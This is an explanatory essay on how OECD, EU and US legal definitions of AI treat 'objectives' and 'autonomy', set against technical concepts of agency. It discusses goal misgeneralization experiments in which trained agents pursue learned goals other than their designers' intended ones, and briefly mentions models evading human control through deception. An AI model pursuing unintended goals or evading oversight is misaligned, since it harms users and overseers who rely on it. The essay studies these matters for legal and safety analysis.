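# Goals and autonomy in legal definitions of AI, compared with technical accounts of agency

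## The legal definitions and where their wording comes from

Legal definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) determine which machines and programs a law about AI applies to. Most current definitions derive from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental group of 38 countries, agreed on in 2019 and rewrote in 2023. It describes a machine-based system that works for some "objectives" and produces outputs that can influence its surroundings, with the added statement that such systems have varying levels of "autonomy". The United States Congress copied the 2019 version into a federal statute, and the European Union based the definition in its 2024 AI Act on the 2023 version.

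Researchers who study agents, meaning things that perceive their surroundings and act on them, use much the same words as the legal definitions. They treat a goal as something a system may or may not have, and they try to define mathematically, or measure in experiments, how strongly a system steers towards one. They are interested partly because a system that steers well towards the wrong goal could do serious harm. The legal wording and the research vocabulary both trace back to a university textbook, which helps explain the similarity.

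### What a scope definition does

Any regulation has to specify what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies, and from when. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, concentrates on what a regulation covers. Drafters usually set this out in two clauses, which together make up the scope definition. One applies the regulation to, say, "AI systems", and the other explains what an AI system is. The maker of a system has no duties under the regulation if the system falls outside this definition, however dangerous it is, and may have few even if it falls inside, because separate tests later in the regulation determine which duties apply.

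The EU AI Act has both layers. It applies to, among others, "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the EU market under their own name, and "deployers", who use one in their work. It excludes systems used only for military purposes and systems that exist only for scientific research. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support AI literacy among their staff. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Article 6 classifies systems as "high-risk", which brings heavy obligations, based on their use or the product they belong to. Software that has learned from past hiring decisions to rank job applicants is high-risk. It counts as an AI system today, but its provider will not face the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027. The EU moved that date from 2 August 2026 because, as the Council of the EU (2026) explains, technical standards and national authorities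 were behind schedule.

A scope definition can go wrong in two directions. An over-inclusive one takes in cases that the law's own aim gives no reason to regulate, and an under-inclusive one misses cases that it should have caught. Schuett ties the first fault to the principle of proportionality, since the EU's founding treaty bars action that goes further than its objectives require, and the second to effectiveness. Four more requirements complete the list:

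- **Precision:** it must be possible to tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition.
- **Understandability:** people without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to apply it.
- **Practicability:** settling a case should take little effort and only the information people typically have.
- **Flexibility:** the wording should survive technical progress.

The requirements that a legal definition be precise and understandable come from the EU principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is void if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The requirements that it be practicable and flexible are based only on good legislative practice.

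By these standards, Schuett finds existing definitions of AI over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, debatable on understandability and practicability, and satisfactory only on flexibility, though he concedes that the grading is subjective. A game-playing program, for example, pursues objectives and influences an environment, but nobody needs protection from it. Defining AI through "goals" also replaces one hard word, "intelligence", with another. The example of under-inclusiveness is a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, this car is not AI, even though it especially needs regulation. The objection is fair against definitions that require a system to achieve its goals, but the OECD wording only requires a system to work *for* objectives, so it still covers the car.

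Schuett argues that "AI" is very vague even compared with the wording courts regularly interpret, and that leaving judges to define it only changes who has to do the work. Schuett proposes that laws set their scope by naming the sources of risk instead of using the term "AI". These sources are how developers make a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. Ideally, a law would combine them, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

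Schuett thought the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already worked this way, with an "empty shell" of a definition supplemented by one annex of techniques and another of high-risk uses. The final Act kept the annex of uses but dropped the list of techniques, and its Annex I now lists product-safety laws. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends more on the definition's general wording than it did in the draft.

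### The four texts

Both OECD wordings come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the OECD's web post *What is AI?* marks the changes between them word by word. The European text is Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The American copy is 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter. All four definitions use the term "machine-based system", and the table compares their other operative words.

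| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2019 |
| Activity | "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2019 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2019 |
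| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2019 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | same as OECD 2019 | no mention |
| Adaptiveness | no mention | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | no mention |

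In the second sentence of the American statute's definition, AI systems take inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

The fourth text is built quite differently. It comes from the law that Congress passes each year to authorise American military programmes. Section 238(g) of the act for fiscal year 2019, named after Senator John S. McCain, has five limbs:

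1. Any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets", as well as any that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight".
2. A system, in software, hardware or some other form, for tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action".
3. A system "designed to think or act like a human", with cognitive architectures and neural networks as examples.
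4. "A set of techniques", machine learning among them, whose purpose is to "approximate a cognitive task".
5. A system "designed to act rationally". The examples are a software agent and a robot, which achieve goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

A system has to meet only one limb of the definition. The list of limbs is open-ended, because the clause opens with "includes", whereas section 9401(3) and Article 3(1) use "means". Goals appear only in the examples in the fifth limb. The word "autonomy" does not appear, though "without significant human oversight" in the first limb expresses a similar idea.

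In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a commentary in a 2026 collection from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Dalton points out that most current AI systems meet several parts of the definition at once. Dalton adds that the fourth part might cover basic statistical models, and that the text does not define how much human oversight is "significant".

### From the textbook to the statutes

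The wording of the legal definitions traces back to a common source, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its central concept is the agent, which receives information from its environment through sensors and acts on that environment through actuators, such as wheels or a screen. An "agent function" maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action.

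Section 238(g), which has been law since August 2018, drew directly on Russell and Norvig's book. The book opens by sorting earlier definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether the standard is human or rational. The third and fifth parts of the section's definition repeat those categories in almost the same words.

The other texts got their wording less directly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traced its origins by comparing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screening 896 academic papers. Between September 2018 and February 2019, a group of more than 50 experts met four times to prepare the OECD's principles. Its report adapted the textbook's diagram and used "AI system" and "intelligent agent" to mean the same thing. The group described an AI system as consisting of sensors, actuators and, between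 them, an "operational logic", which is another name for the agent function.

The two definitions of a basic agent are almost identical, as Sun and colleagues say. But the textbook also describes a *rational* agent, which must choose the action with the best expected result, and the OECD wording has no such standard. The experts also allowed the sensors and actuators to be human, so an AI system need not act by itself. A program that computes a credit score and leaves the loan decision to a bank clerk can count as an AI system, with the clerk as its actuator.

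The OECD's governing council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021. The first sentence of its AI definition is the OECD's. The definition's three steps match the longer definition in the expert group's report nearly word for word, except that the report's version includes models built "manually or automatically" and the Act's covers only those built automatically. Congress also left out the OECD's sentence on autonomy.

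The European Commission's draft of April 2021 borrowed "human-defined objectives" as well and put "content" among the outputs, two years before the OECD did. Influence then ran in both directions. On 8 November 2023 the OECD council adopted the revised definition, and an explanatory memorandum of 2024 gives alignment with the pending EU law as one of its purposes. The OECD lists five aims for the edits:

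- to make clear that objectives may be explicit or implicit;
- to stress the role of input, which may come from people or machines;
- to cover generative AI, hence "content";
- to replace "real" with "physical";
- to reflect that some systems go on changing after deployment.

The final AI Act, dated 13 June 2024, adopted most of the OECD's revised wording. Custis, Walker and colleagues, in the Aspen Digital collection, list Article 3(1) among the texts that used the OECD's 2019 definition, but "implicit" objectives and "infers" both first appeared in the revision. Only the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" follows the 2019 version instead. The OECD had by then moved autonomy into a loose remark that systems differ in how much of it they have, while the EU text includes it in the definition itself.

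Colorado had enacted an AI law a month earlier, on 17 May 2024. Its definition covers any machine-based system that "for any explicit or implicit objective" infers how to generate outputs, and mentions neither autonomy nor adaptiveness. Like the EU, Colorado adds a second test, applying the law's main duties to high-risk systems, which help to make consequential decisions about people in areas like jobs, housing, credit and health care. As of early 2026 the state had postponed the law's application. By November 2025 several other states had passed AI laws with OECD-style definitions, some closer to the federal wording of 2020.

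### Which texts bind anyone

OECD recommendations are not legally binding. They express a political commitment, and countries that sign up are expected to do their best to carry them out. The OECD explains that its definition deliberately leaves liability and regulatory choices to each jurisdiction, and that particular uses may need "additional criteria" to narrow the definition. Sun and colleagues see a difficulty here, since the EU uses this vocabulary to assign legal obligations although the OECD kept it free of legal consequences.

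The AI Act is binding law, unlike the ethics guidelines and recommendations that make up most of the world's AI governance (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU has since amended it once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

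The amendments left the AI Act's definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) unchanged (see the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Union reworded only one definition, "safety component", and added two terms for sizes of company. The substantive changes were to the duties: later dates, two new prohibitions on sexual imagery, and less paperwork for smaller firms.

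Both American texts are law too, but neither places general duties on companies that build AI. Section 9401(3) applies "in this chapter", which sets up a coordinating office, advisory bodies and research programmes. Section 238(g) applies within its own section, and Dalton explains that it helps Department of Defense officials plan, budget and track AI projects. Other documents refer to both definitions. Custis and colleagues count six executive orders between 2023 and 2025 that used the 2020 definition. They also name a 2022 statute and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum that refer to section 238(g), and they regard those references as mistaken. Both definitions remain in law. The 2024 edition of the U.S. Code prints section 9401(3), and Dalton's 2026 entry lists section 238(g) as enacted.

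Schuett's requirements therefore matter more for some of the four texts than for others. A defence department that wants to count its AI projects loses little by counting too many, and a broad definition may even help it win funding. If the EU's definition is too broad, companies have to work out whether a law with bans and fines applies to their spreadsheets, and if it is too narrow, people lose protection.

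### The technical vocabulary: a mouse in a maze

Researchers also take their working terms from the textbook's agent. In a simple computer game, a program might steer a mouse through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. The maze, with its walls, the cheese and the mouse's position, is the *environment*. At every step the program picks an *action* (up, down, left or right). Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks, and the rule may involve chance. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π assigns to action a in situation s. At a certain junction, the program might go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1.

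This policy comes from training rather than from a programmer writing it by hand. The programmer sets the game to give a number after each step, the *reward*: 1 for reaching the cheese, and minus 0.01 for every step. A run that finds the cheese in 20 steps totals 0.8, and one that takes 60 steps totals 0.4. Training adjusts the program little by little so that runs with high totals become more likely. The average total is the *training objective*, the score that training pushes the program to improve. Other kinds of system have other training objectives, and a language model's first is usually accuracy in predicting the next word of a text.

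A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, higher for those the agent prefers. For example, cheese soon might be worth 1, cheese late 0.6, and no cheese 0. A short cut leads to the cheese quickly with probability 0.7 and otherwise into a trap, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The long way is safe and yields 0.6. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the short cut, but would take the long way if the short cut's chance of success fell to 0.5. Unlike reward, which is a signal the programmer builds into the game, a utility function describes preferences. Whether a utility function describes a given program's behaviour well is an open question.

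Now suppose the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze. A policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner earn the same reward, so the training score doesn't show which one the program learned. The programmer then moves the cheese to the bottom left. If the mouse runs past it and settles in the empty top right corner, the program's *learned goal*, what it actually steers towards, was the corner all along. The program still navigates the maze competently, but it goes to the wrong place.

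*Alignment risk* is the risk that a system causes harm by pursuing something its makers and users did not intend. In the maze, the harm is a missed piece of cheese. The concern is about systems with access to a company's code or bank account, where skill at pursuing the wrong goal makes the harm worse. An engineer describing the mouse would distinguish what the programmer wanted, the training objective and the learned goal, whereas Article 3(1) uses only the word "objectives".

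## What the law means by an objective

The AI Act covers systems that work out their outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", but it does not define an objective. The fullest explanations are in the OECD's explanatory memorandum of 2024 and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Both use the word for several different things, and an experiment with a simple computer game shows how much those things can differ. The differences matter most in the United States, where the federal definition of AI refers only to "human-defined" objectives.

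### Four kinds of objective

The OECD sorts objectives into four kinds, which may overlap in a single system. One kind is explicit and human-defined. A developer writes the objective into the program, where anyone who can read the code can find it. It may be an objective function, a formula that scores possible results. For example, a delivery firm's route planner might score each route by its length and search for the shortest. The OECD's own examples include simple classifiers, game-playing programs, planning algorithms and reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards.

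Other objectives are implicit in rules. A driving system may have the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." Its engineers wrote the rule so that the car would obey the law and avoid accidents, but neither aim appears in the program.

Objectives can also be implicit in training data. Engineers train a large language model to imitate human writing, and the model may also acquire the aims reflected in that writing. A model trained on sales emails might steer conversations towards a purchase, although nobody asked it to. The OECD concedes that the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".

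Finally, some objectives are not fully known in advance. The designers of a recommender system decide that it should please its user, but the system may start with only a vague model of what that user likes and refine it with each reaction. The OECD's example uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the outputs serve as the reward.

The OECD sorts objectives into four kinds by where they come from, and language models fit two of them. The post that presents the four kinds says such models have the objective to "predict the next word", which is explicit because it is a formula in the training code. The OECD also uses language models as its example of objectives implicit in data. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first is about the score that training improves and the second is about what the model learns in the process. The same distinction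 applies to reinforcement learning systems. The OECD lists them among its examples of explicit objectives, but an explicit reward does not determine what the trained system will steer towards.

### Objective and intended purpose

Paragraph 24 of the European Commission's guidelines, dated 29 July 2025, describes explicit objectives much as the OECD does, as goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

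A system can have an objective in this sense even if nobody wrote it down or had it in mind, because an outsider can identify it by watching the system. Article 3(1) accepts both explicit and implicit objectives, so a provider cannot escape the Act by showing that it never set a goal. The drawback is that this part of the definition excludes very little, since an observer can describe almost any behaviour as optimising something.

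Paragraph 36 uses "objectives" in another sense. It describes self-supervised learning as a method that uses the data "to create its own labels or objectives". For example, the training program hides a few pixels of a picture, and the model has to predict them. The "objectives" here are only the answers to exercises that the program generates from the data, and people chose the type of exercise. The phrase is therefore not evidence that such systems choose their own aims.

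Paragraph 25 distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends the system. In the Commission's account, objectives are internal and concern the tasks and their results. The intended purpose is external and concerns the setting in which people will use the system and how they must operate it. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. Achieving the objective is only part of fulfilling that purpose. The company also has to fit the assistant into its workflow, the documents may have to be of a certain length or format, and staff may have to keep their questions to one subject.

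Two systems can have the same objective but different intended purposes. For example, a program that scores how closely two texts match could sort recipes or compare CVs with job advertisements. Only the second use would trigger the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties depend on intended purpose.

The Commission's example is less clear about the objective itself. The company hopes for high accuracy. But if the developers trained the assistant on employees' ratings, and employees rated confident answers higher than admissions that the documents didn't contain the answer, the assistant might learn to sound confident. Its objective would be accuracy under paragraph 25, but an observer could deduce under paragraph 24 that its objective was to give confident-sounding answers, and the guidelines don't explain how to choose between the two.

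### Five meanings, one game

"Objective" can name at least five things: what the designer intends, the training objective, the user's instruction, the learned goal, and the goal that an observer attributes to the system. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that separates most of them. Their agents were tiny by current standards, which makes the result easier to follow. (The mouse and the cheese come from the same paper.)

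*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

The *designer's intention* is simple: the agent should collect the coin.

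The training objective matches that intention. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns 0. They call this reward the "intended objective", using one name for both the intention and the score. In other systems the two can differ. If the designers had added a point for every step to the right to speed up learning, an agent could have moved back and forth for 1,000 steps and collected about 500 points without touching the coin. The agent in the actual experiment failed because it scored badly on a reward that did match the designers' intention.

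CoinRun has no *user's instruction*. The agent's only input is the picture on the screen, so a player who wanted it to leave the coin alone would have no way to tell it. An office assistant, by contrast, gets a new instruction with every message.

The researchers moved the coin to find out what goal the agent had learned. During training, the coin had always been next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the character could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it had apparently learned to go right.

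"Go right" is only one candidate for the agent's learned goal, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. The training method used an "actor", the policy that picks the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 runs that reached this wall, the agent walked through it and kept going right, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so the system had two candidates for its learned goal, neither involving the coin.

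Small changes to training produced a different goal. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the original result, also reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent built with another learning method, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", learned to turn back for the coin. It kept learning in the test levels, but without any information about reward there. In all these cases, training rewarded the agent only for the coin. A regulator who asked only for the explicit objective would therefore get the same answer for an agent that seeks the coin and for one that runs past it.

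The *attributed goal* is the one an observer infers from what the system does. Langosco and colleagues call it the "behavioral objective", the reward that the agent appears to optimise, and they write the inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable if an agent with that goal would have been likely to take the observed path. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of one third each for "coin", "right" and "wall". In the training levels all three goals lead to the same path, so a thousand successful runs would leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the agent then runs past a coin in the middle of a level, which an agent seeking the coin would do 5% of the time and an agent with either of the other goals 95% of the time. The probability of "coin" falls to about 3%, and the others rise to about 49% each. Telling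 "right" from "wall" would require a test like the permeable wall.

Counting successes can also mislead an observer about whether an agent is pursuing a goal. In *CoinRun*, characters often run into the coin by accident. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, a small difference that better skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain.

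This makes the Commission's phrase "deduced from the behaviour" harder to apply than it sounds. An inspector's conclusion depends on which situations they have tried and how plausible each goal seemed beforehand. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing those starting probabilities well is generally hard, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments.

The table matches the legal terms to the five meanings as closely as the explanations allow. "Intended purpose" is in the last row because it is close to the designer's intention but concerns the use of the whole product.

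| Legal wording | Closest meaning | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective (OECD, European Commission) | training objective | 10 points for the coin |
| Implicit in rules (OECD) | designer's intention | none, as nobody wrote rules for the agent |
| Implicit in training data (OECD) | learned goal | going right |
| Not fully known in advance (OECD) | the user's wishes, given as instructions or feedback | none |
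| "Deduced from the behaviour" (European Commission) | attributed goal | going right, or reaching the wall |
| Intended purpose (Article 3(12)) | the provider's planned use | measuring how agents cope with new levels |

### Must a person define the objective?

The OECD's 2019 definition, and the American statute that copied it, refer to "human-defined objectives". In a post on the 2023 revision, the OECD explains that it changed this wording to reflect a "scientific consensus" that objectives may also be implicit, for example when a system "is capable of learning new objectives". One of its examples is ChatGPT, the best-known AI product of the time. The old wording fitted ChatGPT badly because nobody explicitly programmed its objectives, which it acquired partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.

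The Aspen Digital collection includes opposing views of the change. Custis points to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which AI models guide the training of another model by principles that people wrote. Principles are at least one step more abstract than objectives, so "human-defined" fits only loosely, and the new wording seems to Custis to capture such cases. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, finds the new wording less clear than the old. She guesses that an implicit objective might be a step that a system sets for itself on the way to a goal someone gave it, which differs from the OECD's reading. For example, a system asked for a sandwich may set itself the aims of getting bread and cutting it. Mitchell objects that a person still defined the goal in that case, but the revision removes that person from the definition.

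The OECD says in its memorandum that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. It adds that some systems can develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes set objectives for other systems.

Congress has kept the old phrase. An executive order of 30 October 2023, which the U.S. Code prints below the statute, repeated it nine days before the OECD dropped it. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but his own later orders use the same definition. The statute only sets up offices and programmes, so hardly anyone has a reason to go to court over its wording. That could change if Congress copied the phrase into a law that imposes duties. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many proposed federal bills use this definition, the one in section 238(g)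 or both. It adds that since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, Congress can rely much less on agencies to settle what its definitions mean. If such a law passed, judges would probably have to choose between two readings of the phrase.

On a literal reading, a person must have set the objectives that a system pursues. The CoinRun agent fails this test because nobody gave it the objective of moving right. Oddly, a trading agent would also stop being "artificial intelligence" when it departed from its owner's instructions and began to cause trouble, and its maker could use the malfunction as a defence.

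The other reading follows the OECD's memorandum and counts an objective as human-defined if it can be traced back to people's choices. The CoinRun agent's objective qualifies, since people chose the reward and put the coin on the right. This reading avoids the strange result, but it makes "human-defined" redundant, because every machine has human makers, and courts usually try to give each word of a statute some effect. It also strains the ordinary meaning of "define", because people who train such an agent cause it to go right without defining that as its objective.

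The literal reading can accommodate a sub-objective that serves a goal a person set, such as getting bread for a sandwich someone asked for. It is harder to apply when a system keeps pursuing a sub-objective that no longer serves the goal, as happened in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests and had become something like a goal. On the literal reading nobody defined that goal, while on the other reading it comes from the people who designed the training levels.

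Systems that set objectives for other systems are now common enough to matter. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes groups of AI agents that break a task into parts and delegate them. When a traveller asks for help planning a trip, for example, one agent might tell another to find three hotels near a station. If the law treats the group as one AI system, the traveller's request is a human-defined objective. But if a company sells the hotel-finding agent separately, that agent's objectives may come only from other machines, which makes it hard to fit within the literal reading of "human-defined".

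The statute reduces this problem by covering any system that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A system therefore qualifies if it is able to serve such objectives, even if it sometimes serves others. The hotel-finding agent could take the same order from a person, and the trading agent that strayed could still follow instructions on other occasions, so both count as AI even if a court reads "human-defined" strictly. Perhaps only a system like the CoinRun agent, which takes no instructions and never learned the goal its designers had in mind, would fall outside the definition, and few companies would try to sell such a system.

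The 2023 executive order fits this broader understanding. It adopted the statutory definition, then defined a class of potentially dangerous AI models partly by their ability to evade "human control or oversight" through deception. Its drafters evidently thought such a model was still AI, although this is not conclusive, since a person could also instruct a model to deceive.

Nathan Walker, in the entries by Custis and colleagues, criticises the American phrase "human-defined objectives", arguing that developers increasingly design AI agents to define their own intentions. He proposes "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" instead. This wording would adopt the broad reading and keep the reference to humans, as Mitchell wants, but "indirect" would cover nearly any objective. The EU avoids the dispute because Article 3(1) does not specify who sets the objective.

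### Systems that "act rationally"

Section 238(g), the American defence definition, also does not specify whose goals a system serves. Its fifth part covers a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that "achieves goals" through activities such as perceiving, planning and acting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) quoted this part as an example of language apparently meant to cover both systems for narrow tasks and artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth).

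Whether a system acts rationally depends on the goal used to judge it. The CoinRun agent is close to perfect when judged on getting to the right, but irrational when judged on collecting coins, since it runs past 10 points that it could easily have. The word "designed" suggests that the designers' goal is the one that counts, and it also means that the system does not have to succeed. An agent trained to collect coins would therefore fall under this limb whatever it had actually learned.

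By contrast, "achieves goals" implies success, so it is open to Schuett's objection about the self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians. But the phrase is part of the examples, and a system can fall under the limb without resembling them. The list of activities is also part of the examples, so a system need not perform all of them, even though the list is joined by "and" and includes communicating, which the CoinRun agent never does. Courts have hardly interpreted the definition, according to Dalton, and they may never need to settle these points for trained systems, since the first limb already covers anything that can "learn from experience" and improve with data.

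## What the law means by autonomy

Article 3(1) of the AI Act covers only systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some capability to work without human intervention. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, so a machine with none is not an AI system. But very little autonomy is enough. A program that waits for a person to type in every query and an agent that runs overnight on a company's servers both qualify.

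### How little autonomy is enough

Paragraph 16 of the guidelines describes a range from systems in which a person operates every function by hand to systems that need no human involvement. Only systems at the manual extreme fall outside the definition. Under paragraph 18, a system has enough independence if it can generate an output that nobody controlled manually or specified "explicitly and exactly". When a clerk pastes a letter into a translation program, the clerk supplies the input but not the translation, so the program qualifies. The Commission's own example is an expert system, which produces a recommendation by applying rules gathered from specialists to facts that a person enters.

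A pocket calculator arguably qualifies as autonomous too, since the person who types 17 × 23 doesn't work out the answer. The Act excludes it on other grounds, because a system must infer how to generate its outputs, and a calculator only carries out rules written by people. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because the ability to infer brings about autonomy. If so, the autonomy condition excludes almost nothing that the inference condition doesn't already exclude, since it is hard to think of a system that infers its outputs but has no independence in producing them.

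In paragraph 20 the Commission asks for "some reasonable degree" of independence, while recital 12 refers only to "some degree". The examples two paragraphs earlier make it hard for a provider to argue that "reasonable" sets a higher threshold. The degree of autonomy matters more once the Act covers a system. In paragraph 21 the Commission advises providers to consider it when they plan human oversight and other safeguards, especially for high-risk uses with little or no human intervention.

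Adaptiveness is optional, since under Article 3(1) a system "may" have it. Recital 12 describes it as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may later produce a different result. A spam filter that its developer trained once and then froze is as much an AI system as one that keeps learning from the messages its user deletes.

Adaptiveness is optional in the Act's definition, so it doesn't affect which systems the Act covers, but it does matter for safety testing. The OECD points out that learning after deployment can invalidate the assurances a developer gave when the system went into use. The developer would have to vouch for every future version, on any data the system might receive, which is much harder than testing a system that doesn't change. The OECD suggests building automatic tests into the learning process, so that a system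 certified as fair doesn't gradually become biased.

### The OECD and American versions

The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. This definition combines learning and acting, which the EU treats separately. A music recommender might retrain itself every night but need an editor to approve each playlist before listeners see it. It learns without human involvement but needs it to act, so the OECD's definition doesn't make clear how autonomous it is. The Commission would class the nightly learning as adaptiveness and, in judging autonomy, consider only how the system produces the playlists.

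The American defence definition, section 238(g), refers instead to tasks done "without significant human oversight", which depends on how closely people supervise the system. If the clerk checks every sentence of the translated letter, the program works under close oversight, but it still has autonomy under the EU test because it produced the sentences itself.

The EU text still has the phrase "operate with varying levels", which the OECD dropped because readers might take it to mean that a single system's level of autonomy changes over time. That reading now fairly describes AI agents, since a user may supervise the same agent closely in the morning and leave it alone in the afternoon.

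### Are predictions the most autonomous output or the least?

The OECD and the Commission both compare the kinds of output in the definition, but they put predictions at opposite ends of the scale of autonomy. The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum ranks decisions as the most autonomous output and predictions as the least. The Commission writes in paragraph 54 of its guidelines that predictions "require the least human involvement", which would make them the most autonomous.

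The OECD and the Commission are probably measuring human involvement at different stages. The OECD seems to be asking how much a person still has to do after the system produces an output. Suppose a device for people with diabetes can predict that the wearer's blood sugar will drop within the hour, recommend less insulin, or cut the dose itself. Somebody has to act on the prediction before it changes anything, but a decision to cut the dose takes effect at once. The Commission, in paragraph 54, seems to be asking how much a person has to do to get the output. The device can make a prediction from its sensor every five minutes without being asked, whereas a text generator usually needs a prompt.

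The Commission does not apply this measure consistently. Four paragraphs later it describes a decision as the result of a fully automated process "without any human intervention", which is the least human involvement possible. It also notes that a recommendation becomes a decision if a system applies it automatically. This classifies outputs by what happens afterwards, as the OECD does. The OECD's ranking is easier to defend, because a nurse who reads a wrong forecast can still disregard it. Neither ranking affects the Act's scope, because Article 3(1) treats all the outputs alike.

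### Three senses of autonomy

People use "autonomy" for three abilities: running without supervision, choosing how to pursue a given goal, and setting one's own goals. A system can have one without the others.

| System | Runs without supervision | Chooses its own means | Sets its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory controller that fills bottles by fixed rules | yes, for months | no | no |
| Navigation app | no, the driver makes every turn | yes, it picks the route | no |
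| Coding agent | depends on the user and the settings | yes, it picks files, tools and steps | only sub-goals, as a rule |

The controller opens a valve, waits for a sensor to register a full bottle, and closes the valve again. An engineer wrote every step. The controller can run unsupervised for longer than the navigation app or the coding agent, yet few people would call it intelligent. The navigation app searches through thousands of possible routes and nobody tells it which to prefer, but the driver can ignore its suggestion. A coding agent that has to repair a failing test may read twenty files, find that a software library is missing, and make installing it a sub-goal, but the overall goal still comes from the user.

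Autonomy in Recital 12 most nearly means running without supervision, although paragraph 18 weakens even that to producing a single output unaided. The recital does not require a system to choose its means or set its goals. A system can pursue the wrong goal without having set that goal itself. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had acquired its goal in training and could not pick another.

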